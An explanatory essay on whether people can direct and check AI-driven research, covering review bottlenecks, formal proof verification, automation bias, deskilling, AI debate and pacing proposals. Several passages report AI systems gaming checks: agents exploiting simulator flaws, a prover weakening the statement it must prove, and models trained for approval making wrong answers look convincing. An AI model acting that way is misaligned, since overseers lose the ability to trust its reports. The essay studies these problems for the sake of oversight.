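Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced 45 potential papers and eight proposed research programmes within weeks. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days to review them. If a batch of that size arrived every month, a full-time reviewer would finish about seven of the 53 items before the next batch came. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* compares efforts to produce more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

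The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has already started limiting submissions to save its moderators' attention. On 1 October 2026 it capped each submitter at two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI and reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies regardless of a paper's quality, because judging quality would take up the attention that arXiv is trying to save.

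### Why being the bottleneck puts people at risk

When a task that only people can do holds up everything else, employers will pay well for people to do it. Those high wages also give employers a reason to replace the workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that machines next take over tasks where labour is unusually expensive.

The pressure to drop the five-day check grows as the rest of the work speeds up. When the example project took 105 days, dropping the check would have saved less than 5 per cent of the time. With fast thinking, it would save about a fifth. If robots then ran the experiments ten times faster, the project would take 7.8 days with the check and 2.8 days without it.

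An employer can save those days safely if a machine does the check at least as well as a person, as Lean does for the steps of a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira think reviewing is an insecure job for this reason. Agents had corrected every error the two researchers know of in their agents' work before a person looked at it, and anyone can run a swarm of agents as reviewers. But no person reviewed the same material independently, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found errors the agents missed.

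An employer can also save the days a check takes by letting people approve work they haven't read. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that outsiders can't tell a signature from a review. In the survey of office workers, 41 per cent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. Managers can see from a schedule how many days a check takes, but they have to test the check to learn how many errors it catches.

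## Can people direct and check work that they cannot do themselves?

People can often judge an answer they would have struggled to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. If technological progress worked like this, people could let machines find the answers, check those answers themselves, and stay in control of systems much cleverer than they are.

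Formal proof offers the best support for the hope that people can direct and check work they cannot do themselves. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it suits language models well because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the models "hallucinate nonsense". In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked others to verify one of his theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin verified it using the proof assistant Lean, with only minor corrections and, according to a talk published by Lean (2026), "without fully understanding the proof".

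A research plan has no such checker. Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s trying to turn messenger RNA into medicines. She struggled to get grants, and in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. The merit of her plan was widely recognized only in 2020, when messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 worked.

In medicine, checking a treatment is far harder than finding one because trials take so long. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, and the cost of developing one has roughly doubled every nine years. Better ideas can make testing harder. If AI designs treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial has fewer people to recruit from. Simulations help weed out weak candidates, but AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulator to score highly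 without achieving what people wanted.

Reviewers can run software to check whether a security flaw is real, but to judge how serious it is they need to know how people use the software. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed about 91 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The model was much worse at judging how serious a flaw was. Of eight published flaws that it had rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring. One flaw was minor because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password to exploit it.

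### Is it the claim that people meant?

Even a perfect checker confirms only the claim it receives. People have to confirm that this is the claim they meant. The specification gap is the difference between the claim they meant and the one the checker received.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem about the maximum of a function. The theorem is much like the statement "every class has a pupil who is at least as tall as everyone else in it", which is worth knowing. Reversing the order gives "for every pupil, the class has a pupil at least as tall", which is trivially true because each pupil is as tall as himself. The two versions of the theorem look very similar in Lean, and current translation systems accept both as faithful to the original. A mathematician who didn't read the Lean closely could cite the trivial version as if it were the deep one.

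A bad translation into Lean can also make a false claim provable. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) gave an AI translator the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator made *x* a whole number, but no whole-number power of 3 equals 5. Since anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) adds that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove when it gets stuck.

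Translators also seem to make mistakes more often when the original step is wrong, which is when people most need the check. In a test of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' written proofs, experts found that the translation into Lean changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common reason was that the software repaired mistaken steps that wouldn't run in Lean, then checked the repaired versions.

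AI is also getting better at translating mathematical statements into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements. Their own agent produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. One of those judges accepted 83 per cent of the translations from each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It still rejected about one in six, and a person who relies on AI judges also has to trust that they read the translations correctly.

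The gap was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and people had written it in Lean before anyone had a proof. Roughly, Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the horizontal coordinate of *s* is ½. A reader needs some expertise to see that the exceptions are harmless. The negative even numbers are zeros that Riemann already knew about, and the function has no natural value at 1, so the library assigns it an arbitrary one.

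Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. To confirm that Alpöge and Claude had proved it and not something similar, the Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the proved theorem, according to the communities' joint announcement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions added (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that the independent checkers are unlikely to share the same one because they are written in different programming languages.

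People could therefore be confident about 17 million lines of code after reading a few of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute is deliberately slower to accept a solution. It will consider paying the prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

### What the 123 software proofs guarantee

Few programs have a short, agreed statement of what they are supposed to do. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a verification company, published machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Experts have long been able to prove things about software, but the work was slow. They spent about 20 person-years verifying the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software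 verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the new proofs as evidence that language models have removed this obstacle.

Claude took its specifications from fuzz tests that programmers had already written. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical claim covering every input up to a set size, then proved the claim about the compiled program, the instructions that a chip runs. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for 239 fuzz-test entry points. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it sometimes patched the library and proved the claim about the patched version instead.

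The proofs guarantee that these test programs won't crash with a memory error on any input within the limit. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, in a mathematical model of Linux. It doesn't cover whether the output is right, so an image library could pass even if it produced the wrong image.

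In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software researcher Keles (2026) argues that people should say which properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He approves of verifying compiled programs because nobody then has to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the models of the chip and of Linux. Flaws can survive in the trusted parts. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents built and proved correct. It still had one flaw in a part that the proofs didn't cover and another in the software that runs Lean programs.

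Telling a model what a program is meant to do can help it find many more bugs. Anthropic tested this on 21 old bugs that broke a rule the software was meant to follow. When Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the rule from the code, it found 8 of the bugs by writing informal proofs. When researchers told it the rule, it found all 21 (Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026)). But models are also getting better at inferring the rule. With another method, reviewing the code without being told the rule, Mythos 5 found 11 bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models recalled some of the older bugs from training, which inflates their scores, but of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none.

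Theorem argues in *lf-lean* that people can keep up with AI by writing one rule that covers many tasks. When Theorem used AI to translate code from Rocq to Lean, the rule was in effect that each translation must mean the same as the original. People wrote this rule once, however many files the AI translated. This works when thousands of tasks have the same aim, but most new products have their own aims.

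Another approach is to let AI choose what people check. Google DeepMind's agents wrote millions of lines of Lean to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review (Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). This makes human review feasible, but the reviewers will miss any problem that the agents didn't flag.

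### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Most machines don't come with a proof, so people supervise them by watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this works badly. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The person must also do whatever the designers didn't know how to automate, which tends to be the hardest part of the job.

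Bainbridge gave several reasons why the supervisor will probably do that part badly. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Their skills fade without practice. An operator who takes over a plant in an emergency has to work out under pressure what state it is in and what it is about to do, which someone already controlling it by hand would know. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the overall result seems acceptable. Bainbridge added that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

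In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 for about a minute over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had very little experience of flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

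Supervisors do much better when they stay involved. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), the historian David Mindell shows that astronauts and engineers argued throughout the Apollo programme about how much of the flying the computer should do. Many astronauts had been test pilots and didn't want to be passengers. In the end, the astronauts and the computer shared the flying. On all six Moon landings, the commander took over from the automatic targeting near the end, but the computer still translated his control movements into engine and thruster firings. Neil Armstrong used this mode to fly past a boulder field where the automatic system would have landed.

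The computer also overloaded during Armstrong's descent and displayed alarm codes that he didn't recognise. Controllers in Houston told him within seconds to carry on. They could do so because they had unnecessarily aborted a landing over a similar alarm in a rehearsal two weeks earlier, and an engineer named Jack Garman then wrote out what every code meant. As Bainbridge recommended, people who understood the software had practised for its failures.

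In his later book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), Mindell uses examples from aircraft, submarines and spacecraft to argue that full autonomy is a myth, because even a machine that runs by itself acts on decisions its designers made earlier. He thinks the most useful systems let people move between more and less automatic control. He describes airline pilots who land in fog by hand, guided by symbols projected onto a screen in front of them, instead of monitoring an automatic landing. His cases all involve machines whose goals and behaviour people had specified in some detail. An AI agent that can choose its own smaller research problems depends much less on its designers' earlier decisions.

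### Laws that require a person

People who supervise a usually reliable machine also tend to believe it, which psychologists call **automation bias**. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that warned them of most events. When the aid did not warn them of an event, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while students with no aid noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students with the aid followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they had been told that the gauges were always right.

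Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A reviewer who often accepts wrong suggestions adds little safety, and may be worse than no reviewer if the organisation relies on the review.

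In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He thinks such policies are harmful because they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and then blame the employees overseeing them when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before it starts using the algorithm.

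The European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, though in more detail than most laws. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. When AI is used to identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

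Skitka's group tested something close to two of these safeguards in 2000. Fewer people followed bad advice after being warned about automation bias, but people still missed events when the aid didn't alert them. Pairs made as many mistakes as people working alone. The pairs worked together, while the Act requires separate checks, which should work better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

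The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Under these rules, a hospital will need a person who can overrule its diagnostic AI. The rules will have little direct effect on invention, because the Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research and development, such as an agent that chooses a laboratory's next experiment.

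### Do supervisors lose their skill?

Bainbridge's warning about fading skills is hard to test, because researchers must measure how well people work without the machine after they have grown used to it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics still did some colonoscopies without the AI, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before they introduced it.

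| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, so finding fewer of them is serious. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill.

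The bottom row of the table shows that doctors using the AI found adenomas less often than the same clinics had before they had any AI. Such AI usually raises the detection rate, which suggests that something else had changed as well. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics also did far more examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The study wasn't a randomised trial and covered only three months on each side of the AI's introduction. Its result fits what Bainbridge predicted, but it can't show how much of the drop came from lost skill.

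Losing a skill to a machine matters for oversight even if it never lowers the quality of routine work, because a supervisor is there for the cases in which the machine is wrong. Someone whose skill has faded will spot fewer of the machine's errors and may also change more of its right answers to wrong ones, so overruling the machine becomes less likely to improve the result. The loss does little harm when the machine always supplies the skill. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, and few of them suffer for it.

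### Can AI help people judge?

Many AI safety researchers accept that unaided people won't be able to check very capable systems, so they want to use AI to help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed one method in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. An argument for a false answer must contain at least one false step. The opponent can point to that step, so the judge needs to check only a small part of a long argument. The method assumes that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

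Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about short stories. The debating models could read the story and quote from it, but the judges saw only the quotations and arguments. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without help. When a weaker language model was the judge, its accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because a good debater gains more from arguing for the correct answer.

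Later experiments were less consistently encouraging. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and science, using weak models to judge stronger ones. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks this comparison gave mixed results. In those tasks the judge had all the information but lacked ability, which is closer to the position of a person supervising a superhuman researcher. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19, on which people already had strong opinions. Judges who heard a debate were about 10 per cent more accurate than those with a single adviser.

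A dishonest debater can still exploit the method by making an argument so complicated that neither side can find the mistake in it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one model breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to locate the error. They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Nobody knows how many real research questions meet that condition.

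Help from AI can also make people worse judges. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes per question to assess the models' answers. The training barely improved the answers, but people approved wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, because the models had learned to make mistakes look convincing. Relying on a single adviser rewarded for approval is therefore dangerous, and adding an opponent rewarded for finding its mistakes is a sensible precaution. However, the questions in these experiments always had a right answer. Two models debating which of two research plans is better would mostly be making predictions that nobody can yet check.

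### Who decides what counts as progress?

A common argument is that people would still have to say what the work is for, even if AI eventually solved all these problems and checked its own work better than people could. An AI can work out that one battery design is cheaper, another lasts longer and a third avoids cobalt from dangerous mines, but it can't determine by experiment which of these matters most. This argument rests on the philosopher David Hume's eighteenth-century claim that reason finds the means to our ends but can't supply the ends. On this view, people are necessary because progress means getting more of what people want, or ought to want.

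The argument shows that aims must come from somewhere other than the facts about batteries, but not that people must do the thinking about those aims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their choices. A machine that learned this well enough could choose the battery that people would have chosen after long reflection. People would then be the source of the aim without deciding anything.

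It is difficult to infer people's aims from their behaviour, because people often act against their own wishes. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may badly want to stop. People also discover what they want partly by making decisions and by arguing with others who want something different. Tomašev and colleagues note that the outcomes of research aren't all comparable or reducible to economic value. When a new technology helps some people and harms others, a machine that predicted each group's preferences perfectly would still need a way to weigh them. Choosing how to weigh them is a political decision, and many people would object to a machine making it even if they liked the result.

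Machines can also change people's aims. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to suggest a few phrases favouring one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it, often without their noticing any influence. If people ask AI systems every day which problems are important, it may become hard to tell whether the systems are serving human aims or producing them. Teachers, newspapers and advertisers have always shaped people's aims too, but an AI system could reach a billion people, far more than any single teacher.

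Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could affect a whole society in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason weakens if machines do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue. Votes and laws remain, but companies that earn their money from AI can use that money to influence both. People can gradually lose the ability to change course without any machine seizing power or disobeying anyone, because each organisation replaces people when its competitors do.

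Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and often neglect their citizens. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, but oil didn't replace Norwegian workers, and most of them still pay taxes. A state that needed almost nobody's labour would test such institutions more harshly than any country has so far. The outcome depends on whether votes, property and law can protect people who have lost their bargaining power as workers. People could also use AI advisers to defend their interests, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt this will be enough if those who delegate more to machines keep outcompeting those who delegate less.

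### Keeping people in charge by decision

People can still insist on a role even if the results no longer depend on them, and in November 2026 the leaders of two AI companies proposed ways to do so. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a company that had built a much stronger model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

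Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

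OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing a limit on **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Models that predict text better have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies to use more reinforcement learning.

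Waiting is easier to enforce, since anyone can count days, but it helps only if people can learn something useful in that time. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof in a single day, but software repairs are slower. Between September and November, Anthropic's public register of security flaws gained 4,613 findings and only 15 fixes, according to an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A new model's intentions are harder to check than a flaw in a program, so 60 to 90 days could pass without people learning much more about whether to trust it.

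David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in "AI leaders beg". He meant that a company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Lawmakers have reason to be suspicious of the details, because testing and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic. But the waiting period would mostly help competitors, because it delays whichever company has just moved ahead and gives the others time to catch up. It would also give that time to companies in countries without such a law, which the American government might find harder to accept than slightly less competition at home.
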